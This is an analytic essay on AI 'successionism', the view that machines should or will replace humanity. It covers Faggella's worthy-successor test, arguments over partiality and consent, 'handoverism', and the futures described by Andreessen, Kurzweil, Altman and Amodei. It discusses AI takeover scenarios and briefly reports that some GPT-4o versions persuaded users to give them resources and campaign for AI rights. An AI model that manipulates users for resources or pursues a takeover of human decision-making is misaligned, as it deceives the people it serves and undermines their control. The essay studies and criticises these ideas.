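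Faggella says such a successor must be conscious, so that its achievements are good for somebody, and must have autopoiesis. Biologists use this word for the way a living thing makes and maintains itself, but Faggella uses it to mean the ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asks why anyone should insist on this torch if another could carry the flame much further.

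Faggella's test requires more than intelligence. A superintelligence that felt nothing, which selection might produce, would fail it however many problems it solved. Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, has a similar condition in its title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In Wright's *AI After Us* (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. According to LeBigData's *Et après l’humain ?*, Faggella wants to slow AI down so that people can make sure it is going in the right direction. He therefore rejects the claim that maximising intelligence will turn out fine by default, though he wants to steer towards a future that most people would not choose.

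His test would be hard to apply because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and asking it won't help much. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) points out that AI companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while the AI characters that spread without such supervision tend to claim consciousness and arouse people's protective instincts. Both answers reflect what serves the company or helps the character spread.

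"Gladly prefer" is also a poor standard, because a machine could meet it by being persuasive. Kulveit notes that some versions of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than a superintelligence, persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Their success in persuading users is not evidence that they had made progress in moral philosophy.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), having agreed to name only the keynote speakers among the people she quoted. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and members of think tanks that help shape US AI policy. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI could remain a tool, Faggella told him that he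 was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Some of the guests were transhumanists, who hope that people will use technology to become something better, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if nobody did, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This is little consolation, because a library could also preserve human writing after all its readers had died.

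It is unclear how common these views are. Samuel says they are not fringe. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says few people hold such beliefs, but those who do are in very influential positions. Both could be right, and we can't infer what most AI researchers think from a guest list that Faggella chose.

### What a successor might leave out

Even a successor that passed Faggella's test might create a future of little value. In a 2009 post called "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel as if it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either.

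Suppose a future's value depends on ten things, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the average of the scores, a future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the last is still worth 0.9. If its value is the product of the scores, the same future is worth 0. Yudkowsky thinks that several human values, though not all, work more like the second case.

One objection is that people can lack some of these values and still live good lives. Someone may have no interest in music, or almost never get bored, but they live among people who differ from them and have little power to change the world. A superintelligence with no wish for variety would have no reason to spend an hour on an experience worth 9.99 if another was worth 10, and it might be deciding how everyone spends their time.

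Faggella's requirement that a successor keep creating new experiences would rule out repeating one experience forever. But a conscious and endlessly inventive mind without sympathy could invent new forms of torture. Faggella could add sympathy to his list, then honesty and whatever else turned out to be missing. The longer the list, the more the successor would have to resemble people at their best, and the less likely anyone would be to build it by accident.

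Yudkowsky's view allows for human values to change. But he argues that changing them for the better requires a standard for what counts as better, and he thinks the only such standard is in human minds. A moral realist would reply that the standard lies in the moral truth, which a machine might grasp better than people do. This is the same disagreement as the one over the better-values argument.

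Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle advanced AI, has published a defence of eventually handing over to AIs that pursue the good. It offers several replies to the fear that the result would be alien. One is that a handover only has to beat the alternative, and the future may well be far from ideal in any case. Another is that human values will change enormously over long periods even without AI. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker because people's values have shifted within limits set by a shared biology. Romans and modern Europeans disagree about slavery, but both get bored, love their children and dislike pain. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a related test, whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. A good civilisation might fail that test, but worrying about a failure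 is understandable.

### Preferring our own kind

Could people still refuse to make way for a successor that had every value anyone could ask for? In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. The philosopher Peter Singer had popularised the word in the 1970s, when he argued that ignoring an animal's suffering because of its species is like ignoring a person's suffering because of their race. A speaker in another Vox article points out that humanists once wrongly denied that animals had feelings or moral standing, which makes it tempting to go further and give up any special attachment to humans.

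Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, answered the charge in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay published in 2006. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. In his view, things matter to somebody, and people have to start from what matters to them. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better if they managed human beings or got rid of them. Williams thought that anyone tempted to help the aliens should face the question "Which side are you on?" Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us."

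A racist could also ask which side you are on. Williams replied that people openly give and accept "He's a human being" as a reason for helping somebody, whereas racists usually feel the need to invent a further excuse, such as that the other race is stupid. His reply is only partly convincing, because some racists have needed no excuse, and a reason that people give openly can still be a bad one.

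In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery defends a preference for our own kind without claiming that humans are worth more. People love their own families without thinking everyone else should love those families best, and few would agree to replace their relatives with cleverer, kinder strangers. She would rather see our actual descendants spread across the planets slowly than have AI do it faster and produce more total good.

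Moravec and Sutton would say that AIs are our actual descendants. Panickssery answers that apes evolving into people is very different from chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, only for the llamas to become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. AI models learn from human writing, so in one respect they are closer to humans than the llamas are to the chimpanzees. But they don't grow out of human bodies and families, and nobody yet knows how much of a human character they share.

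Partiality has limits. A father may save his own child from drowning rather than two strangers, but he may not kill two strangers to give his child a longer life. Similarly, preferring humans wouldn't justify torturing conscious AIs that already exist, but it may well justify not creating a successor, because if nobody builds it, no one exists to be left out. A strict utilitarian would disagree, because on that view failing to create a vast amount of happiness is as bad as destroying it. But people who don't feel obliged to have as many children as they can have already rejected that view in practice.

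A more troubling difficulty, raised in one reply to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, is that if everyone is free to pursue what they prefer, then AI researchers are free to build their machines and the machines are free to take over the universe. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of partiality has to say that some ways of pursuing a preference are wrong. Obvious candidates are harming people and overriding their decisions.

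People can prefer humanity without wanting to keep it exactly as it is. Samuel thinks older forms of humanism fail because they treat human nature as fixed, even though farming changed the shape of our jaws and technology keeps changing how we live. Panickssery's position allows for such change, since even greatly changed descendants would still be our descendants.

### Nobody has agreed to it

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to carry out succession would have to use force or trickery. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable starts from the premise that nobody speaks for all of humanity. But if that is true, nobody can agree to succession on humanity's behalf, so succession would be illegitimate under his own condition that change should be voluntary.

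Sutton could reply that the Industrial Revolution went ahead without everyone's permission. That is true, but people could regulate factories afterwards and their grandchildren could undo some of the damage, which would be impossible if humans were extinct.

Requiring consent wouldn't rule out every kind of succession, though. If more and more couples chose to raise an AI instead of a child, so that each human generation was three-quarters the size of the one before, today's population of 8.2 billion would fall to less than one person in about eighty generations, or some two thousand years. Nobody would have been forced or deceived. Someone who regrets that outcome must care about humanity continuing, as well as about people's right to choose.

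Kulveit goes further and says that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for all the people who might otherwise live. But anyone who thinks a successor isn't wronged if nobody builds it should say the same about people who are never born. Kulveit's better reason for caution is that nobody yet understands consciousness, meaning or value well enough to know what would be lost. He thinks that individuals and societies could still become much wiser, and that they should not hand over to machines before then, if they ever do.

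Critics have begun to use the word "handoverism" for plans that would let AIs take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. He warns that the complaint about Anthropic comes largely from OpenAI, a competitor, and says that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected handover. But he also thinks that every alternative to handover he has heard, except not building superintelligence, is worse or would break down. If he is right, companies could bring about succession without intending it and without anyone having argued that it would be good.

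### Why the view appeals

Kulveit's essay is mostly about why successionism spreads, and he deliberately leaves aside whether it is true. He treats ideas as competing for people's minds, and thinks an idea can win by relieving a painful conflict between beliefs.

People who build advanced AI have several such conflicts. Most know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they work on it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will surpass them at what they are proudest of, and they don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Successionism resolves these conflicts by casting the builder as a hero, the outcome as good and resistance as pointless. Kulveit thinks that people assemble the view from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the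 campaign against speciesism and the comparison of AIs to children.

The explanation is plausible, though he offers no survey or experiment to support it. One could test it by checking whether people become more sympathetic to successionism after they start working on advanced AI. An explanation based on recent anxiety in AI companies doesn't fit Sutton and Moravec well, since Moravec was making his case in the 1980s.

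Kulveit's explanation can weaken one kind of evidence for successionism, but even if correct, it wouldn't refute the view. If people in AI companies would find successionism attractive whether or not it were true, then the belief of many clever people there is little evidence for it. The view could still be true, just as a man's bank may be sound even if he believes so because he would be terrified to think otherwise. Someone would have to look at the bank's accounts to find out.

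A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, since they too have reasons to enjoy being the few who see the danger and might save the world. Kulveit accepted that he should have used more than one example. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, so such explanations can lower confidence in true beliefs as easily as in false ones.

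## What the good future is supposed to look like

People who want machines to succeed us at least say who would inherit the future. Anyone who promises instead that maximising intelligence will turn out fine for humans should be able to say who will be alive, what they will do all day, who will make decisions and what will be lost.

The most likely places to find a description of the good future are Andreessen's manifesto, Verdon's notes, Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and two essays by the heads of AI companies: Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

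| | Who lives there | What they do all day | Who decides | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 50 billion people, then more on other planets | Work, build and invent | Buyers and sellers | Some choices, which machines will make |
| Verdon | Bigger and smarter civilisations, eventually not biological | Find energy and grow | Nobody in particular | The human form |
| Kurzweil | People merged with machines, and re-creations of the dead | Much the same as now, with more talent | Not stated | Very little |
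| Altman | People like us, some of them "plugged in" | Family, games, and jobs that would look fake to us | Society, within limits it has yet to set | Whole classes of jobs |
| Amodei | Healthy, long-lived people in every country | Friends, hobbies and difficult projects | Democracies, if they win | Most paid work, in the long run |

### Fifty billion people and their pencils

Andreessen calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated". He follows the economist Julian Simon, who called people the ultimate resource because their ideas make everyone richer. Andreessen expects abundance to support more people, who will create more abundance. He also expects everything they own to become as cheap as a pencil, so that nobody will mind if a borrower doesn't return it.

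Machines can't make more land, though. The Earth has about 1.8 hectares per person today, including deserts and ice, and would have 0.3 hectares per person if the population reached 50 billion. Houses by the sea would not become as cheap as pencils, and neither would anything else that people want partly because others can't have it.

Andreessen also wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. The average American uses about 10,000 watts, counting factories and cars. A thousand times that for each of 50 billion people comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly three times the power that the Earth receives from the Sun. Almost all of it would end up as heat, so the planet would be far too hot to live on. Andreessen doesn't say that the population and energy figures apply at once, and people could use some of the energy in space. Still, a description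 this specific is useful because readers can check what it would require.

In Andreessen's future, people spend their days working. He thinks human wants are infinite, so there will always be jobs. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks the state would end up keeping people like "zoo animals". One of the enemies he names is Nietzsche's Last Man, who is comfortable, wants nothing difficult and works only as a pastime. Andreessen never explains why a world of nearly free goods and machines that solve every problem wouldn't produce such people. He wants people to be proud and useful, but the more capable the machines are, the harder it is to see what people would be needed for.

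He insists that "we are not Utopians", and lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies. He says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which takes people as they are and leaves them to make their own choices. This fits poorly with his call for "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into people who can advance technology, though he mostly means education and practical skills. He offers no view on how to live amid abundance, because he regards techno-optimism as a material philosophy that allows for religion, politics and different ways of life. That is a reasonable limit for a philosophy of economic growth. But he also admits that machines will make decisions for people. He says new freedoms will "more than offset" this, which is hard to assess because he doesn't say which decisions he means.

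### Growth without a destination

Verdon describes the good future in less detail than Andreessen does, partly on principle. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he warns that trying to keep humanity in a "static equilibrium" would be a recipe for catastrophe. He instead offers a direction, towards civilisations that find more energy and turn it into "utility at grander and grander scales". Utility here means usefulness to civilisation as a whole, so a civilisation could have plenty of it while its members had miserable lives.

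Verdon is more concrete in a footnote about politics, where he imagines an archipelago of "network states", communities with different rules that compete for members and capital until a few workable models emerge. People would have some say, since they could leave a state they disliked. Being able to leave would help them less if the states came to value machines more than human members, and Verdon expects intelligence to become non-biological as it spreads to the stars.

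Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* forecasts that tiny robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud, that medicine will push lifespans beyond 120 years, and that software will create approximations of people who have died. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critical book about Silicon Valley's hopes for the future, collects Kurzweil's predictions that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music, and that by 2045 they will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

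If that figure means what it seems to, the brain a person was born with would do about a billionth of their thinking. Kurzweil accepts that the non-biological part will predominate and sees it as an extension of what glasses and pacemakers already do. But a pacemaker doesn't change what a person thinks, whereas a mind that is almost entirely new might not care about the same people and things as the old one. Kurzweil believes people would become more themselves through this change, but it could also be described as successors gradually replacing them.

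The same doubt applies to Kurzweil's plan to re-create his father, who died in 1970, from 50 boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and other people's memories. He says the result would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". But if a computer had produced this likeness while his father was still alive, there would have been two of them, and the original would hardly have been content to die because the copy could carry on. So even if all the technology worked, it isn't settled who would be living in Kurzweil's future.

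At a conference in 2024, Kurzweil said that by 2029 a diligent person would gain a year of life expectancy for each year that passed, and that members of the audience would live to 500. People who stopped ageing would still have accidents, but if their chance of dying each year were one in 1,000, about 61% would survive another 500 years. Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player before 2000. But he also predicted in 2009 that by 2024 technology would restore him to a biological age of 40, which Becker notes doesn't seem to have happened.

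Becker reports a future in which machines satisfy every desire at once. Its largest omission is politics. Some desires conflict. Two people may want the same house, the same husband, or opposite laws for their country, and no amount of intelligence can give both what they want.

### Lakes and fake jobs

Altman reassures readers that in the 2030s people will still love their families, make things, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this is a low bar, because people in 1000 BCE did all those things too. A future can therefore keep everything on Altman's list and still differ from the present as much as the present differs from 1000 BCE.

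Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are just playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He expects demand for human work to last because people care about other people and don't care much about machines. Chess is some evidence for this, since millions still watch human players whom any phone could beat. But the farmer would be wrong to call a nurse's or an electrician's job fake, because their patients and customers would be worse off without them. If machines could do every job better, workers who felt important might be mistaken, and Altman doesn't say whether that would matter.

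He says that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people can in theory have anything else, but much of the difficulty is in the governance. He also says that engineers must first align AI with what people "collectively really want over the long-term", though he doesn't explain how anyone would find out what eight billion people collectively want. His example of failed alignment is social media, whose algorithms keep people scrolling against their long-term interests. Once AI is aligned, he says, access to superintelligence must be cheap and widespread.

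### Amodei's better-drawn half

Amodei gives by far the most detail. He expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Manton (2024), in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, quotes this prediction as the essay's summary. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in the same period, partly because some cures are easy to distribute. A malaria vaccine that people take once is easier to deliver than a drug they need for every infection, and releasing altered mosquitoes wouldn't require treating anyone individually.

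Amodei is less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 a head. At 20% a year, that would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Reaching China's level of about $13,000 would therefore take slightly more than ten years, and longer if the 20% refers to total income rather than income per head, because the region's population is growing.

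He is less confident about politics. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour democracy and peace as he thinks it will favour health, because it can also improve dictators' propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, then share the benefits with countries that support them. If this worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991", named for the year the Soviet Union fell, in which democracies stay dominant permanently. People in countries outside the coalition may wonder who would restrain its members.

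Amodei's section on work and meaning is his shortest, which he says reflects "a lack of clear answers" rather than a lack of concern. He thinks meaning comes mostly from other people, and that an activity doesn't become pointless because a machine is better at it. He enjoys swimming and video games, and doesn't mind that someone else can cycle up a mountain faster than he can.

He finds the economics harder. He expects that people will for a while do the parts of each job that AI can't, and earn more for it, but that eventually AI will be so good and so cheap that this stops working. He mentions a basic income, or an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. Many people would resent having machines judge how they live, even if the judgments were generous. He admits that no one has yet imagined the new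 economy well and that some versions of it would be exploitative.

The detail in these futures doesn't support the claim that maximising intelligence will turn out fine by default. Amodei described what might happen "if everything goes right", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he says his earlier essay was about a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". Altman's gentle future is also conditional. Verdon, who comes closest to trusting the process unconditionally, describes his future in the least detail of the five.

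### Reasons for leaving it blank

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that speculation about AI is "steeped in vagueness", which leaves room for unfounded claims by both utopians and alarmists. But some people have respectable reasons for being vague.

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the term "singularity", thought humans could not foresee what more intelligent minds would do. In a 1993 essay he wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Becker reports that when people pressed Vinge for details, he usually answered, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?"

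He may be right that nobody can predict the details. A beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that she will win, but only by knowing what she is trying to do. Similarly, a forecast that superintelligence will turn out fine requires some knowledge of its goals, even if its methods are unforeseeable. Vinge didn't make that forecast, and he listed human extinction among the possibilities.

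Some of this future may still be predictable. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggests choosing a particular technology, assuming AI of a stated ability, and estimating how long that AI would need to build it. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, so the forecast doesn't require a model of the smarter ones. Its example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful predictions and that the failures might look less encouraging. The method could help predict what people will be able to build, but not whether they will be glad they built it.

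Another defence is that blueprints for a perfect society have done great harm. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that anyone who tries to build an ideal society from a plan needs concentrated power and will tend to silence people who complain. He preferred small reforms aimed at specific evils. Hayek added that no planner could know enough to run an economy, an argument that both Verdon and Andreessen use.

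Popper and Hayek had good reason to fear such plans, but describing a future doesn't force people to live in it. A description lets people object in advance, as neighbours can when they see an architect's drawing. Popper's own method also requires some description, because a reformer makes a small change, compares the result with what she expected and reverses the change if it did harm. Building superintelligence as fast as possible would be a very large and perhaps irreversible change. People who favour it but refuse to say what they expect from it avoid drawing up a blueprint, but they still propose the kind of sweeping change that Popper thought was the most dangerous part of utopian planning.

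Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a gentler explanation in a 2021 blog post, "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly". He thinks that described utopias tend to sound dull, because nothing goes wrong in them, and homogeneous, because one description has to suit everyone. They also sound alien, and people dislike what is very unfamiliar. A future might therefore be wonderful to live in and still repel anyone who reads about it. Amodei similarly worries that many such descriptions have a science-fiction tone and bring in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

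Karnofsky's point is a good reason not to reject a future merely because it sounds strange. An office worker's day of typing at a screen would have sounded bleak to a medieval farmer. But a future can also repel readers because it would be bad, and if a writer doesn't describe it, they can't tell whether it is bad or only strange. A writer who says "I can't tell you what it will be like" may be honest, but then has no basis for saying that it will be fine.

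### A typical day in utopia

Some writers have tried to describe the good future. In a series of posts completed in January 2009, Yudkowsky set out his Fun Theory, an account of what would make a very long and comfortable life worth living. He was partly answering George Orwell, who had noticed that writers can describe hell convincingly but not heaven. Orwell thought the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens was convincing because their happiness was incomplete and came only once a year.

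Yudkowsky advises would-be utopians to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in their utopia for some time, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You will never have to work again", but two months later he may be bored. Andreessen's vision of goods as cheap as pencils does poorly on this test, because people welcome falling prices at first and then get used to them.

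His answer is that people need challenges hard enough to engage them and that they can meet by their own efforts. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. He also wants people to live in groups small enough that each can be among the best at something, since anyone who compares themselves with billions of others will nearly always lose. He would rather have a superintelligence change the background conditions of life than keep stepping in to help, because people with such a helper would stop being the main characters in their own stories.

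The theory reflects Yudkowsky's tastes. Plenty of people are happy with gardens, prayer and the same walk every morning, and might find a lifetime of rising difficulty exhausting. He would presumably let them live that way. By 2009 he no longer believed that intelligence would bring about any of this by itself, and he used the details to show how much a machine with slightly different goals could leave out.

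Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that AI is safe, society is fair and technology can do whatever physics allows, then asks what would be left for people to do. In the shallow version of the problem, people lose paid work but can still fill their time with exercise, shopping, learning or bringing up children. In the deep version, these activities lose their practical point as well. A pill keeps people fit, software chooses clothes that suit them better than any they would pick themselves, and a machine comforts their children better than they can.

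Bostrom finds that pleasure would survive, and so would the texture of experience, such as the appreciation of beauty. People could still do things for their own sake, as Amodei does when he cycles. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as a golfer does in wanting to get the ball into the hole with a club. Having a robot carry it there wouldn't help. Other people's wishes and traditions could also give someone real reasons to act. If a friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, a machine can't do that for you.

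The wedding speech seems the most convincing of these because the purpose comes from outside the person. Someone who invents a purpose to avoid boredom knows she could drop it tomorrow. Bostrom therefore supplies much of what Amodei's section on meaning leaves out, but he assumes that the problems of safety and politics have been solved. According to the techno-futurist claim, nobody needs to work on those problems.

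Smaller projects describe less perfect futures. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, published two scenarios for 2035 as *AI Pathways*. In one, people develop powerful AI mainly as tools under human control. In the other, they spread power widely and put defensive technologies first. Both are meant to be attractive, and both depend on people deciding not to build the most capable and independent machines as soon as they can.

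### How large the target is

People who expect a good future without steering may be assuming that most futures with advanced technology are good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that few futures come close to the best possible. They call a future that achieves most of the value it could have a "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place". *How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew might arrive because the island is enormous, or because they can navigate to a small one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small, so a society that avoids disaster but doesn't aim for eutopia will probably miss it.

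How hard a good future is to reach depends on how its parts combine. The earlier worry about a successor without boredom concerned a single missing value, but a future could also have every value and fall short on each. Suppose ten things matter, perhaps including health, freedom, friendship and the treatment of animals and of any machines that can feel, and each reaches 80% of its best. If the value of the whole is their average, it also reaches 80%. If it is their product, it reaches 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To reach 90% if the values multiply, each of the ten would have to reach about 99%.

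Neither model is right for everything. The total happiness in a world is the number of people multiplied by how long they live and how happy they are, so 80% on each of these gives only 51% of the best total. Music and food are more like items to be averaged, since bad food doesn't make the music worse. Slavery is a harder case. A society that kept slaves might also have splendid art, science and friendships. The slavery wouldn't make the art worse, but few people would simply average it in with the good things. Someone who cares mainly about total happiness has to accept more multiplying than someone who thinks a world is good enough once everyone has a decent life.

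But a future can be fine without being close to the best. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) raises the possibility of a "common-sense eutopia" that is far better than today's world but still a small fraction of what people could achieve. If the best future were a thousand times as good as the present, a future 11% as good as the best would still be about 110 times as good as the present, and most people would gladly accept that. So Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument doesn't refute optimists who would settle for common-sense eutopia. It is more of a problem for people who want to hurry because the possible gains are astronomical. On the product model, a little carelessness could lose most of those gains.

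An outcome can be easy to reach even if it is a small fraction of what is possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to make them. Hardly any possible genomes would produce wings either, but wings evolved without an engineer because they helped their owners survive and breed. A supporter of the selection argument might cite wings as an example, but a good life for everyone would need some similar advantage to spread in the same way.

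Amodei thinks that many different attempts to imagine a good world produce roughly the same picture, because simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and freedom build on one another. For example, if it is wrong for a child to die of a preventable disease, it is wrong wherever the child lives. He even suggests that these values tend to win, as they do for the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels. People agree about much of this, especially medicine. They agree far less about how many people there should be, what they owe to animals, or whether a computer program could have rights, and on the product model a mistake about any one of these could greatly reduce the future's value.

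According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill wants people to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for a detailed utopia. This answers Popper's fear of blueprints better than leaving the good future undescribed, because it gives people something to judge without deciding for their descendants how to live. It is less clear whether anyone can do much to bring viatopia about, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his approach. Viatopia would at least have to keep its options open and be able to correct its mistakes, so a society trying to reach it would need to know, before each irreversible step, whether it could still change course.

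## Social theorists on intelligence, power and purpose

A society that wants to reach viatopia has to keep judging its own aims. Some twentieth-century social theorists doubted that modern societies could still do this. Later critics have asked whom people call intelligent, who profits from the belief that superintelligence is coming, and why that belief sounds so much like a religion. Most of these writers addressed broader questions than whether maximising intelligence will turn out fine, but their criticisms apply to different parts of that claim.

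### Means without ends

The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "rationalisation" for the spread of calculation, fixed rules and expert knowledge through modern life. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), he described how a means can outlast its purpose. Some Calvinists worked hard and lived plainly because they took success in their work as a sign that God had saved them. They reinvested their profits, and their businesses grew. Competitors then had to work the same way to survive, whatever they believed, and this pressure continued after the religious purpose eventually faded.

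In a 1917 lecture on science as a vocation, Weber said that medicine can show doctors how to keep a dying patient alive, but not whether the patient's life is still worth living. He agreed with Tolstoy that science can't show people how they should live.

Max Horkheimer, who led the group of German social theorists known as the Frankfurt School, went further in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). Philosophers such as Plato had thought reason could discover which aims are worth having. Horkheimer believed that modern societies recognised only instrumental reason, which works out the best means to an end and takes the end as given. By that standard, a man who climbs a mountain for the view is wasting his time unless he can say that the exercise keeps him fit for work, and someone who says justice is better than oppression is merely reporting a taste, like a preference for one colour over another.

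Horkheimer was a Jewish exile from Germany, a technically advanced state that had just organised the murder of millions. He thought that ideals such as justice and tolerance were left over from religious and philosophical traditions that people no longer believed in, so there was little to protect these ideals once they became inconvenient.

Horkheimer was describing existing institutions, where people had consciences but had lost a shared way of asking what the institutions were for. His argument may sound like the orthogonality thesis applied to countries, but that thesis is about which minds could exist, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a dangerous one. Horkheimer would also have objected to the usual definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter, for example, measure how well an agent earns rewards, whatever the rewards are for, which is close to a formula for instrumental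 reason.

The software firm that told its engineers to double their pull requests is a small example. The target didn't help them decide whether the extra code was worth having.

If Horkheimer is right, the problem-solving argument fails because solving more problems doesn't necessarily make lives better. Something is a problem only for someone with an aim, and a society that can't judge its aims would use extra intelligence to pursue bad ones faster. Conditional optimists should worry too, because such a society would also be bad at directing how intelligence is used.

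He seems to have exaggerated. Over the two centuries in which instrumental reason supposedly took over, many countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote and began to argue about the treatment of animals, and people gave reasons for these changes of aim.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, gave an account of how this is possible. He argued that Horkheimer had overlooked how people reason when they try to reach agreement. A parliament that debates assisted dying is reasoning about ends, even if nobody there shares Plato's view of reason. But Habermas also thought that markets and bureaucracies tend to crowd out this kind of reasoning. It is an open question whether AI would leave more or less room for it, though gradual disempowerment would presumably leave less.

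The older kind of reason that Horkheimer describes has also led people to bad conclusions. Aristotle thought that reason could discover the proper order of things, and he concluded that some people are slaves by nature.

### Intelligence as a ranking of people

Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves because they lacked the reason that fits others to rule. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces how people have used that idea since. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified rulers by descent or divine right. From the seventeenth century, they again treated intellect as a reason to rule. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones. Colonial powers wanted to justify conquest, and the claim that better reasoners are born to rule let them present taking other people's land as a duty.

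Psychologists later expressed the ranking in numbers. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", believed that poor people were poor because they were less intelligent and that they should have fewer children. Alfred Binet had designed his intelligence test to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists used it to rank everyone. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book that put "Nordic" people at the top and black Americans at the bottom. According to Cave, the book contributed to stricter immigration laws, which kept many Jews out of the United States as Nazism grew stronger. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

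Cave objects to the assumption that intelligence matters more than anything else. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, and notes that people in the eighteenth century put hard work and thrift first. He takes no side on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want people to stop using the word "intelligence".

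His history is most damaging to the successor argument. People used to defend rule by the clever by claiming that one group was more intelligent than another and should therefore rule. The claim of greater intelligence was false when people applied it to races, but it could be true of a machine. Even then, it would be wrong to conclude that the machine should rule. Thomas Jefferson, who kept slaves himself, explained why in a letter of 1809. He wrote that Isaac Newton had a better mind than other people but "was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". If Jefferson was right, greater intelligence doesn't entitle a machine to humanity's future, and supporters of the successor argument need another reason for handing it over.

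This criticism does not refute Sutton's prediction, which is that the most intelligent will gain power whether or not they have a right to it. Faggella partly avoids the criticism by requiring a successor to be conscious. A supporter of the problem-solving argument could say that cheap machine intelligence would weaken the old ranking. If a farmer in Malawi could get the same medical advice as a banker in London, a clever doctor's knowledge would no longer be a privilege of the rich. This is plausible, but the farmer and the banker would both depend on whoever owned the machine.

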